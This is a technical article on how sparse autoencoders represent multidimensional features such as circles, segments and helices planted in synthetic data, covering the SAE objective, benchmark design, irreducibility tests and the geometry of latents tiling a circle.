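# Testing sparse dictionaries on planted circles, line segments and other multidimensional features

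## Background: sparse dictionaries and features that need more than one direction

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It re-expresses each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, the dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute, use SAEs to find out which variables a language model represents. Many dictionary entries respond to something a person can name, such as Arabic script or base64-encoded text. Such an entry suits a variable that is either absent or present to some degree. Other variables, such as the day of the week or the orientation of a curve in an image, have values that run in a loop. Since 2024, researchers have tested how SAEs handle such variables by planting circles, segments, spheres and helices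 in artificial data, where they know the right answer.

### Why split activations into directions

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token (a word or part of a word). An activation vector with $d$ entries is a point in $d$-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the entries.

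The simplest way to interpret the vector is one entry, or neuron, at a time, but this often works poorly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) had proposed an explanation, called superposition, in which a network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and making the directions only nearly perpendicular. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others look slightly active too, but the interference does little harm if every feature is rare. In the paper's smallest demonstration, a network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the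 network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became sparser, it kept more of them. In slightly larger networks, the extra features settled at first into opposite pairs, with each pair sharing an axis.

On this picture an activation vector is a sum, and the interpreter's job is to recover the terms:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is a direction, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly it is present, and $b$ is a constant offset. Bricken and colleagues applied this decomposition to a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of up to 131,072 directions. The problem then has far more unknowns than equations, and it has a useful answer only because nearly all the $f_i(x)$ are zero on any one input.

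Sparse dictionaries rest on the linear representation hypothesis. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) split this hypothesis into two claims and disputed only the first, that every feature lies along a single line. The second is that a model's state is a simple sparse sum of such features.

In 2026, several researchers questioned the need for sparse dictionaries. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description as SAEs do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of sampled cases. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for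 the unreadable neurons of an early, much-studied vision model. If these researchers are right, fewer people will need SAEs. But the problem of loops would probably remain, since a continuous variable can also be spread across a set of neurons.

### The SAE objective

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $z$, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $x$. In the standard version, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write it:

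$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's decoder direction. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on using many latents, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two.

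The natural penalty is L0, the number of nonzero latents. It counts faint and strong activations equally, and it provides no useful gradient for training because a small change to an active latent leaves the count unchanged. The usual substitute is L1, the sum of the activations, which does respond to small changes. However, Gao and colleagues point out that L1 also pulls every positive activation towards zero. For one latent whose unit-length direction matches a feature of strength $a$, minimising $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ gives $z = a - \lambda/2$, so with $\lambda = 0.2$ a feature of strength 1 is reconstructed with strength 0.9. An SAE could also lower the L1 penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking all its activations and lengthening its decoder directions to compensate. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) note in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* that Bricken and colleagues prevented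 this by holding every decoder direction at length one.

Later designs control the number of active latents more directly. JumpReLU SAEs give each latent a learned threshold and train on L0 with approximate gradients. TopK SAEs drop the penalty. On each input they keep the $k$ largest activations, set the rest to zero, and minimise only reconstruction error. Bussmann and colleagues introduced BatchTopK, which keeps the largest $n \times k$ activations across a batch of $n$ inputs, so one input can use more latents than another. On GPT-2 Small, their SAE used a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others.

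In all these versions, activations cannot be negative, so a latent can add its decoder direction to the reconstruction but never subtract it. A variable that runs from $-1$ to $1$ along one axis therefore takes two latents with opposite directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes the set of possible reconstructions as a cone for this reason. In a plane, two latents reach only the wedge between their directions. Reaching every point around a circle takes at least three, or four if they lie along the two axes. If the circle is present on every input, the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ can shift the whole shape into one wedge, so that two latents are enough. This is a poor solution for a feature that is usually absent, because the latents would have to undo the shift on every input that lacks it.

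### Latents are not features

Bricken and colleagues use "feature" both for what their SAE learned and for what they suppose the network contains. The tests are easier to follow if "latent" means one unit of the dictionary and "feature" means a variable in the data. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) use separate symbols for the two in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*.

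An SAE can reconstruct activations well even if its latents don't match the network's features. Gao and colleagues give an extreme case, in which an infinitely wide SAE that uses one latent at a time reconstructs every vector perfectly by having a latent near every point, but reveals nothing about the structure of the data. Milder versions of this problem occur in practice. As Bricken and colleagues enlarged their dictionary from 512 latents to 4,096 and then 16,384, the number of latents for base64 text went from one to three to many more. The network may have many base64 features that the larger dictionaries resolved, or it may have a continuous variable that they divided more finely. A real network has no independent list of features to check against.

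Elhage and colleagues gave this lack of ground truth as their reason for using synthetic data, and the same reasoning applies to testing SAEs. The experimenter chooses the features, generates vectors from them, trains the dictionary on the vectors alone, and then compares what it learned with the original features. For one-direction features, the comparison can give a very clear result. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), researchers projected sparse vectors into 32 dimensions and ran a related dictionary-learning method on them at many dictionary sizes. They plotted reconstruction error against the information needed to write down the dictionary and its activations. The best trade-off occurred where the dictionary size equalled the number of planted factors. But this kind of test relies on the assumption that each feature should have one dictionary entry, and the right number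 of entries for a circle isn't obvious.

### Why the days of the week need two coordinates

We number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday and place day $\alpha$ at the point $(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7), \sin(2\pi\alpha/7))$, so the days are equally spaced around a circle. Engels and colleagues use the same formula.

| Day | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
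| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Reading off a single direction is equivalent to keeping one column. The cosine alone gives Tuesday the same value as Sunday, Wednesday the same value as Saturday, and Thursday the same value as Friday. Tilting the direction slightly breaks these ties but gives the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday, because the readings fall along one side of the circle and rise again along the other. No tilt puts the days in their weekly order, and a line would also give the week two ends that it doesn't have. With both coordinates, "two days later" is the same rotation from any starting day.

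Engels and colleagues define when a multidimensional feature is just a combination of simpler ones. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift of the axes, it splits into two statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude are their example of independent parts, and a code with one direction per dog breed is an example of parts that never occur together. A circle meets neither condition. A cosine of 0.62 leaves only two possible values for the sine, and the coordinates remain dependent however the axes are rotated. Real data seldom fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use graded scores for how reducible a feature is.

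A harder objection is that a model might hold seven separate directions, one per day, that happen to lie in a ring. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah concedes that any multidimensional feature can probably be understood as a collection of one-dimensional ones. Olah suggests that continuity would favour the circle. If the model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the space between the days has meaning. Engels and colleagues ran a similar test on Mistral 7B, an open language model. The phrase "very early" moved a weekday's position towards the day before, and "very late" moved it towards the day after. This is decent evidence for a continuous variable, at least in that model.

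The hypothesis that results keeps the sum and changes the terms:

$$x = \sum_i V_i\, f_i$$

Now $f_i$ is a short list of coordinates instead of a single number, and $V_i$ is a matrix whose columns span the small subspace containing feature $i$. Different features' subspaces are nearly perpendicular, and most features are zero on most inputs. If each matrix has only one column, this reduces to the earlier hypothesis.

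Olah's note argues that little of value is lost in the change. The important properties of linearity are that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling, and neither requires a feature to be one-dimensional. Scaling does constrain the geometry, because each point on the circle becomes a ray from the origin. The angle of the ray represents meaning, and position along it represents intensity. A day-of-the-week feature that varies in strength therefore fills a ring with some width. Planted data can include this radial variation or leave it out.

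### Intrinsic and embedding dimension

The curve or surface that a multidimensional feature traces out is its feature manifold. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that they use the word "manifold" partly by convention and partly in the hope that it fits, since nobody has shown that real representations meet the strict mathematical definition. The manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of free parameters needed to specify a point on it. Its embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest linear subspace that contains all of it.

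A circle centred on the origin has intrinsic dimension one, because a single angle specifies each point, and embedding dimension two. A helix, with coordinates $(r\cos\theta, r\sin\theta, c\,\theta)$, also has intrinsic dimension one, but its embedding dimension is three. A straight segment has intrinsic dimension one, and its embedding dimension is also one if its line passes through the origin. Otherwise, its two ends lie in different directions from the origin, so its embedding dimension is two. Subtracting the segment's mean reduces this to one, so it matters whether an experimenter centres a shape before planting it.

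Neither number is a count of latents. The embedding dimension is the number of directions needed to span the shape, and a dictionary with non-negative activations can need more latents than that. The embedding dimension is the right quantity for defining superposition, which Bhalla and colleagues say begins when the embedding dimensions of all the features add up to more than $d$. A 128-dimensional space has room for 128 perpendicular directions but only 64 circles in perpendicular planes, so a sixty-fifth circle has to overlap with the others.

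### Where the question came from

Olah and Josh Batson studied planted circles before anyone trained an SAE on them, in a "feature manifold toy model" included in the Anthropic update of May 2023. The model was motivated by curve detectors in vision models. A network could represent a curve's orientation with one neuron for the angle, or with two for its sine and cosine, yet earlier work had found about ten neurons, each responding to a narrow range of orientations. To study this, they arranged many artificial features evenly around a circle. Each data point had a random angle $\theta$ and a magnitude $m$, and switched on the features near that angle. The feature at angle $\phi$ took the value $m\cos((\phi-\theta)/\ell)$ if that angle was within range and zero otherwise. The length scale $\ell$ set how finely the network had to distinguish positions. They reported that the small network broke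 the continuous circle into discrete units, though they called the results extremely preliminary and suspected that the finest-grained case was a failure of training. They studied how a network stores a circle, which left open how a dictionary would recover one.

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues raised the possibility of higher-dimensional feature manifolds, some of which would have no unique description as a finite set of one-dimensional features. They wrote that this might explain why their latents kept splitting as the dictionary grew, and might also mean that asking for the correct number of features is not a well-posed question.

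In 2024, Engels and colleagues made the speculation testable. An early version of their paper, which reported circles for days and months in two language models, prompted Olah's July note on what "linear" should mean. They had found the circles by grouping SAE latents with similar decoder directions. To check this method on data where the answer was known, they planted multidimensional features, including circles, in artificial vectors and trained SAEs on those vectors.

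## Building the test data: which shapes to plant and how to mix them

Engels and colleagues planted very simple data. Each sample was a point in ten dimensions, drawn with equal probability from one of two unit circles in perpendicular planes. The circles never overlapped or appeared together, so any trouble an SAE had with them came from their shape. Real activations contain many features at once, in overlapping subspaces. Later test collections therefore mix dozens of shapes, and their designers have to decide how often each shape appears and how much the shapes' subspaces overlap.

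### The generator

To make one sample, the experimenter:

1. draws a small set $S$ of active features from the collection;
2. draws a position $\theta_i$ on each active feature, such as an angle on a circle;
3. converts the position into coordinates $\gamma_i(\theta_i)$ in the shape's own low-dimensional space;
4. places those coordinates in the activation space with a fixed matrix $V_i$;
5. adds up the results, plus a little noise $\varepsilon$.

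$$x = \sum_{i \in S} V_i\, \gamma_i(\theta_i) + \varepsilon$$

If the activation space has $d$ dimensions and shape $i$ has embedding dimension $k_i$, then $V_i$ has $d$ rows and $k_i$ columns. The columns are perpendicular and have length one (an orthonormal frame), so the shape keeps its proportions. To get a random frame, the experimenter fills a matrix with normally distributed random numbers and applies a QR decomposition, which replaces the columns with perpendicular unit vectors spanning the same subspace. Each shape keeps its frame for the whole data set. Scoring depends on the generator's records of which shapes were active, where on each shape the point fell, and what each shape contributed to the sum.

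A three-dimensional example is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a circle lies in the plane of the first two axes and a segment lies along the unit vector $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$. Both are active, with the circle at an angle of 60° and the segment at position 1.

| | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Segment | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Sample | 1.10 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

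The dictionary receives only the bottom row. Someone who knew the circle's plane and read off the first two coordinates would get an angle of 38° and a radius of 1.4, because the segment's direction has a component in that plane. This interference is easy to remove here. The circle contributes nothing to the third axis, so the 0.80 there gives the segment's position, and subtracting the segment recovers the circle's angle of 60°. This works because the shapes need $2 + 1 = 3$ dimensions and the space has three. A second segment would raise the total to four, and no fixed linear formula could then separate all the shapes. Separating them would require using the fact that some are usually absent.

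### Two published collections

Bhalla and colleagues planted 48 shapes, six variants of each of eight kinds, in a 128-dimensional space, with exactly four active in each sample. They generated two million samples for training and another million for evaluation, and added noise of standard deviation $10^{-5}$ to each coordinate. They kept the noise this small so that the scores would reflect how an SAE organises the shapes rather than how well it removes noise.

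| Shape | Intrinsic dimension | Embedding dimension | What differs between variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1 | 2 | radius |
| Sphere | 2 | 3 | radius |
| Torus (doughnut surface) | 2 | 4 | the two radii |
| Möbius strip (band with a half twist) | 2 | 3 | width |
| Swiss roll (rolled-up sheet) | 2 | 3 | length of the spiral, height |
| Helix | 1 | 3 | pitch |
| Flat disk | 2 | 2 | radius |
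| Segment | 1 | 1 | length |

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) uses a larger collection of 128 features to test a dictionary whose unit is a small subspace. Of these features, 64 are straight segments and 64 are curved shapes, including circles, spheres, helices, tori, disks and Swiss rolls. As before, the space has 128 dimensions and each sample sums four features, but there are only 300,000 samples. In one version of the data, features fire independently, and in the other, certain features tend to fire together.

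The amount of data per shape differs between the two collections. With 48 shapes, each is active in one sample out of 12, or about 167,000 of the two million. With 128 features firing equally often, each is active in one sample out of 32, or about 9,400 of the 300,000. If a dictionary does worse on the 128-feature collection, the reason may be that it was trained on fewer examples of each shape.

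### How crowded each space is

The embedding dimensions in the table add up to 21, so six variants of each shape bring the total to 126, two fewer than the 128 available. The torus entry is doubtful because the paper calls it a Clifford torus, which needs four dimensions, but gives a formula that begins and ends like the one for an ordinary doughnut surface, which needs three. If the torus needs only three, the total is 120.

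Either way, the total is below $d$, so the collection doesn't meet the paper's definition of superposition, although Bhalla and colleagues present it as a toy model of manifold superposition. The 128-feature collection does meet the definition. Jerpelea and Ananthram give no total, but their segments need one dimension each and their curved shapes two or three, so the total is between 192 and 256. In a later experiment they gave their dictionary 128 one-dimensional blocks, 38 two-dimensional blocks and 90 three-dimensional blocks. If they allotted two blocks to each feature, the features need $64 + 38 + 135 = 237$ dimensions.

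The formal threshold has little effect on the amount of interference, because random frames overlap even when there is room for them not to. If the shapes are all about the same size, four active shapes in 128 dimensions produce about the same interference in both collections. Projecting a sample onto a circle's plane picks up, on average, 2/128 of the squared length of each of the other three shapes. For a circle of radius 1, this gives a typical error of about 0.22. A fixed linear map could remove nearly all of that error in the 48-shape collection, as in the three-dimensional example, but no linear map could do so in the 128-feature collection, where a dictionary has to rely on sparsity.

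Results from the 48 shapes are therefore good evidence about shapes that overlap and mix sparsely, but weaker evidence about superposition. One more sphere would have raised the total to 129 and met the definition, but it would hardly have changed the problem, so a test of superposition needs a total well above $d$.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a much more crowded benchmark, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, or about 21 per dimension, but every planted feature is a single direction with a varying strength. Some features form families, in which a "child" can fire only when its "parent" does and no two children of the same parent fire together. These families are still reducible in the sense of Engels and colleagues, like a code with one direction per dog breed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso leave manifolds to future work and say that evaluating SAEs on them is difficult.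 An online *manifold SAE research proposal* outlines an extension in which a function from a circle, sphere or torus into activation space would replace a feature's single coefficient and direction.

The benchmark still helps with interpreting tests on shapes, because SAEs perform imperfectly on it too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature and scored it by F1, which penalizes missed detections and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best SAE design reached about 0.88, while classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, which probably explains part of the shortfall. Even so, a poor score on a planted circle doesn't show that the circle's shape caused the problem. The experimenter needs one-direction features in the same data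 for comparison, and can use the 64 segments in the larger collection.

### Size, strength and offset

Several further choices fit into a more general version of the formula:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} s_i\, V_i\big(\tilde\gamma_i(\theta_i) + o_i\big) + \varepsilon$$

Here $\tilde\gamma_i$ is the shape after centring and rescaling, $s_i$ is its strength on this sample, and $o_i$ is a fixed offset from the origin. Bhalla and colleagues set every strength to 1 and every offset to zero.

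They rescale each shape by drawing 50,000 points from it, subtracting the mean, and dividing by the root-mean-square distance of the points from that mean. Every shape then has a typical size of 1. Without this step, the outer edge of their largest Swiss roll would lie about 14 units from its axis. A point there would have about 800 times the squared length of a point on a circle of radius 0.5, so an SAE trained on squared error would fit the roll and treat the circle as noise.

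The rescaling also removes much of the variety in the collection. The six circles started with radii from 0.5 to 3, but now all have radius 1 and differ only in orientation. The same is true of the spheres, disks and segments, so the 48 shapes include at most 28 different ones. Shapes of equal size still spread their variance over different numbers of axes. A segment has all its variance along one axis, a circle has half along each of two, and a sphere has a third along each of three. A single well-placed direction therefore explains more of a segment than of a sphere.

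Varying the strength $s_i$ adds radial variation, which is worth including because the circles that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 have it. The largest component of variation in those clusters was usually an intensity, which appeared as the circle's radius, and they suggest thinking of the whole structure as a cone. The general formula produces a cone, which needs three dimensions instead of two, if the strength varies and the offset points out of the circle's plane. For one-direction features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that more variable strengths helped SAEs learn the right directions but lowered F1, because faint activations were hard to tell from interference. Experiments on single shapes show that radial variation also affects how many latents an SAE uses to represent a circle.

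A centred segment passes through the origin, which causes a labelling problem. After rescaling, it runs from about $-1.73$ to $1.73$. On roughly 6% of the samples in which it is active, its contribution is shorter than 0.1, and at exactly zero an active segment is indistinguishable from an absent one. Any score based on whether a latent fires when the feature is active will therefore penalise an SAE for missing contributions close to zero.

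Moving the segment away from the origin solves this and also changes how an SAE can represent it. If the segment runs from $(1, -1)$ to $(1, 1)$, two latents pointing at its ends can reconstruct every point on it, and both are active everywhere except at the ends, where only one is. A centred segment also takes two latents, but they never need to fire together. This difference matters for any method that groups latents by how they fire.

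### Co-occurrence and frequency

Bhalla and colleagues choose their four active shapes uniformly at random, so a given pair appears together in about 0.5% of samples. In real text, related features appear together much more often, so two latents that often fire together may belong to one shape or to two shapes that tend to co-occur. Jerpelea and Ananthram built their correlated version to test the effect of this co-occurrence, and it misled methods that regroup an SAE's latents by their firing patterns.

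They don't describe how they introduced the correlation, but the method in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would also work for shapes. For each sample, the generator draws one normally distributed number per feature, with chosen correlations between them. A feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold set by its desired frequency, such as 1.28 for a feature that should fire 10% of the time. Two such features fire together in 1% of samples if their numbers are independent and in about 3% if the correlation is 0.5, while each still fires 10% of the time. In the benchmark, stronger correlation raised the share of variance that SAEs explained but slightly lowered F1, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute to SAEs mixing correlated features into a single latent. An experimenter who measured only reconstruction error would see an improvement and miss the drop in F1.

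Features can also differ in frequency, which in the benchmark ranges from 40% of samples down to 0.05%. At equal strength, the most common feature contributes 800 times as much to the training loss as the rarest, and an SAE with limited latents may fail to represent rare features. Every shape in the 48-shape collection is equally common, so the collection cannot be used to test whether an SAE would give a rare circle fewer latents than a common one.

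The same applies to positions on a shape. A planted week could have more Mondays than Thursdays, and the latents might then cluster near Monday. Positions can also be uneven by accident. For example, drawing a sphere's two angles uniformly bunches the points near its poles, since the circles of latitude are smaller there.

### Curves that ripple through extra dimensions

An ordinary circle's intrinsic and embedding dimensions are too close to show which one determines how many latents are needed to represent it. Bhalla and colleagues expect the embedding dimension to matter when a small group of latents spans the whole shape, and the intrinsic dimension when latents cover it patch by patch. In their collection, the two dimensions differ by at most 2.

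A rippled circle separates them. It has the usual cosine and sine, plus faster waves of the same angle in extra dimensions:

$$\gamma(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\,(\cos\theta, \sin\theta, \cos 2\theta, \sin 2\theta, \dots, \cos m\theta, \sin m\theta)$$

With $m = 3$, this is still a closed loop with one free parameter, and every point is at distance 1 from the origin, but the loop spans six dimensions and is about 2.2 times as long as a plain circle. Points 30° apart have a cosine similarity of 0.87 on the plain circle and 0.46 on the rippled one, so the ripples make neighbouring positions easier to tell apart.

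Language models may contain such curves. Bhalla and colleagues studied a set of dates in the open language model Llama 3.1 8B and found some latents that fired on every tenth year and others that encoded the decade. A curve with a ten-year ripple would produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations.

Rippled circles also show that the number of planted features depends on how the positions are drawn. Two circles in perpendicular planes are two features if their angles are drawn independently. If the second angle is always twice the first, the sum of the two points traces a rippled circle with $m = 2$, which is a single curve. An experimenter who correlates positions as well as firing may therefore plant fewer features than the records list.

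### Checking that a planted shape is irreducible

Engels and colleagues write their two conditions for a reducible feature as equations in $a$ and $b$, the two parts of its rotated and shifted coordinates. The feature is separable if some rotation makes the parts independent:

$$p(a, b) = p(a)\,p(b)$$

It is a mixture if some rotation and shift splits its distribution into two non-overlapping pieces, one of which has $b$ fixed at zero:

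$$p(a, b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1 - w)\,p_2(a, b), \qquad 0 < w < 1$$

The symbol $\delta(b)$ stands for a distribution with all its weight at $b = 0$. A feature is irreducible if it is neither separable nor a mixture. For noisy data, two indices give graded scores, one for separability and one for mixture.

The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a feature's components $a$ and $b$ over all rotations of the feature. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about the other, so a low index means that the feature is nearly separable. For a two-dimensional feature, the estimate uses 1,000 angles and sorts the points into a 40-by-40 grid at each one. On a perfect circle the true mutual information is infinite, so the estimate depends on the size of the grid cells, and values are comparable only if they come from the same grid.

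The mixture index measures how much of the feature fits in a thin band:

$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(v \cdot f + c)^2\big]}\Big)$$

In two dimensions, $v$ and $c$ define a line, and the index is the largest share of points that lie close to any one such line. A high value suggests that part of the feature is one-dimensional. They search for the best line by gradient descent, with $\epsilon = 0.1$. They obtained the following values on four synthetic shapes, labeled a to d.

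| Shape | Share of points in the band | Lowest mutual information | Their reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 63.96% | about 0.37 bits | likely a mixture |
| b | 17.84% | large | irreducible on both tests |
| c | 7.94% | under 0.5 bits | likely separable, unlikely to be a mixture |
| d | 25.90% | under 0.5 bits | contradictory |

One caption describes shape d as irreducible and another as likely separable and likely a mixture, so shape d doesn't help in deciding which features to count as irreducible.

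Shapes with known formulas give better reference points. A two-dimensional normal distribution, which is separable, has a mixture index of 7.97%, almost the same as shape c. A perfect circle has an index of about 22%, because a band placed just inside its edge runs along a stretch of the curve. Seven exact points for the days of the week score 29%, because some lines pass through two of them. This agrees with Engels and colleagues, who remark that a continuous circle should have a lower mixture index than one made of separate points. A score of 20% to 30% is therefore consistent with a true circle.

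Some of the shapes in the published collections do badly on this test. The two coordinates of a uniformly filled disk share only about 0.21 bits of information, less than those of shape a, so the disk is close to separable. A circle whose radius varies a lot can lose its irreducibility completely. For example, if the radius follows a Rayleigh distribution, the points form a normal cloud with independent coordinates.

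A Clifford torus in four dimensions is the product of two circles in perpendicular planes, so it is exactly separable when its two angles are independent. If the tori in the 48-shape collection have this form, each is a pair of circles that are always active together, and an SAE that gives each circle its own latents describes the data correctly. The ordinary doughnut surface doesn't split this way, so anyone reusing the collection should check which formula its code uses.

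## Training on one shape: why a dictionary tiles a circle

When an SAE is trained on a collection of 48 or 128 shapes, how it represents one circle depends partly on interference, how often the circle appears, and how many latents the other shapes take up. Training on a single circle removes these factors. Two coordinates describe every sample completely, so whatever the SAE does with its spare latents comes from the shape and the training objective.

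### One circle, 2 to 24 latents

Before their two-circle experiment, Engels and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with 2 and with 10 latents on points drawn uniformly from a unit circle in the plane. They trained for 20,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.001 and a sparsity penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$. In the SAE with 2 latents, both latents were active on every input, and the offset moved the reconstructed circle back to the origin. In the SAE with 10 latents, the offset was close to zero, the decoder directions spread out around the circle, and only some of the latents were active at any one point.

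Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on the same shape, using an L1 penalty, and drew the arc on which each latent fired. The larger SAEs covered the circle with more latents, each active on a smaller arc, which is called tiling. As the tiles became finer, the total loss fell only slightly, but it kept falling until dozens of latents covered the circle.

Engels and colleagues remark that an SAE with several latents has no natural choice of directions on a circle. By symmetry, rotating the whole dictionary by any angle leaves the loss unchanged, so two training runs can give different but equally good sets of latents for the same circle. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this accounts for some of the instability researchers have seen when they train SAEs twice on the same language model.

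### What an extra latent saves

If every decoder direction has length one, the activations that reconstruct a point $x$ exactly must add up to at least the length of $x$. They reach that minimum only if every active latent points in the direction of $x$. A circle has points in every direction, so with any finite dictionary some points need a total activation above the minimum, and adding a latent in the direction of one of those points would reduce its total.

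Elementary geometry gives the size of the saving. Place $n$ latents evenly around a unit circle, $\alpha = 2\pi/n$ apart, and take a point at angle $\varphi$ past one of them. The two nearest latents reconstruct it exactly with activations

$$z_1 = \frac{\sin(\alpha - \varphi)}{\sin\alpha}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha}, \qquad z_1 + z_2 = \frac{\cos(\varphi - \alpha/2)}{\cos(\alpha/2)}$$

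Averaging the sum over all positions between the two latents gives a mean L1 cost of

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

If only one latent may be active, the best activation for a point at angle $\varphi$ from the nearest latent is $\cos\varphi$, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\varphi$. The average error is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{n\,\sin(2\pi/n)}{4\pi}$$

| Latents | Mean L1 cost, exact reconstruction from two latents | Mean squared error, one active latent |
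|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.654 | 0.293 |
| 4 | 1.273 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 1.055 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 1.034 | 0.032 |
| 24 | 1.006 | 0.006 |

The arrangement with two latents and a shifted offset has a sparsity penalty of at least 2, because both latents are on nearly everywhere. That is the highest penalty of all the arrangements, even though this one uses the fewest latents.

Both columns approach their limits at the same rate. For large $n$, the excess L1 penalty and the squared error are each about $\pi^2/3n^2$, so doubling the number of latents removes three quarters of the remaining excess. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the full L1 training loss is 1 for an SAE that does not represent the circle. With the best possible activations, the loss falls to 0.122 with 4 latents, 0.103 with 8, and 0.098 with 24, and no dictionary can go below 0.0975. This fits the slight improvement that Michaud and colleagues saw.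 The first four latents account for almost all of the reduction, and whether an SAE uses twenty more on the circle depends on which other features those latents could represent.

Engels and colleagues make a similar argument using L0. If only two latents span a circle, both have to be active on every input, so the penalty at $\lambda = 0.1$ is 0.2. With one active latent, the loss is 0.1 plus the error in the right-hand column, and this total is less than 0.2 once the circle has six latents.

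These figures are the possible savings, and a trained SAE won't reach them exactly. The formula for $z_1$ gives each latent a pointed peak, but a ReLU latent's activation along a circle is a smooth hump.

### Segments, centred and off-centre

A straight segment can offer nearly the same saving if it lies away from the origin. The segment from $(1, -1)$ to $(1, 1)$ covers a quarter-turn of directions from the origin. With one latent pointing at each end, the L1 cost is 1.414 at every point, even the midpoint, which is only 1 unit from the origin. A third latent pointing at the midpoint lowers the average cost to 1.207. More latents can lower the average no further than 1.148, the average distance of the points from the origin. The largest possible saving is therefore 0.266, close to the 0.273 available on a circle that starts with four latents.

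Using more than two latents doesn't lower the penalty on a segment centred at the origin, because all its points lie in one of two opposite directions and two latents already reach the minimum. The penalty depends on how many directions the points lie in from the origin, not on whether the shape is curved.

A ReLU encoder can't produce the activations the third latent needs, which are positive in the middle of the off-centre segment and zero at both ends. Along a straight line, a ReLU latent's activation can only rise or only fall, so the stretch where it fires always reaches one of the ends. A ReLU SAE can still reduce the total activation a little if the two end latents turn inwards, to 30° on either side of the horizontal axis, and two more latents point up and down along the segment. These four latents reconstruct every point with activations that sum to 1.366 on average. That is a reduction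 of 0.048 with two extra latents, whereas ideal activations would have given a reduction of 0.207 with one. I expect a ReLU SAE to use few latents on such a segment, but neither Engels and colleagues nor Michaud and colleagues trained on one.

A circle is curved, so a straight boundary can cut off a single arc. This lets ReLU latents tile a circle of fixed radius.

### The same incentive in higher dimensions

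In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) extend this picture beyond the circle by proving two results about ordinary dictionaries. They use these results to motivate a dictionary whose unit is a subspace.

The first one counts directions. Take a feature with embedding dimension $d$ and consider only its points of length $t$. The dictionary may use at most $k$ directions per point, with positive or negative coefficients, and must reconstruct every point to within an error $\varepsilon$. Dalili and Mahdavi assume that the points fill at least a small cap of the sphere of radius $t$ in the feature's subspace. If $k < d$ and $\varepsilon$ is small compared with the cap, the number of directions $N$ must satisfy

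$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ depends on $d$, $k$ and the size of the cap. If $k$ is at least $d$, then $d$ perpendicular directions reconstruct everything perfectly. They say that a feature splits when it needs more than $k$ directions.

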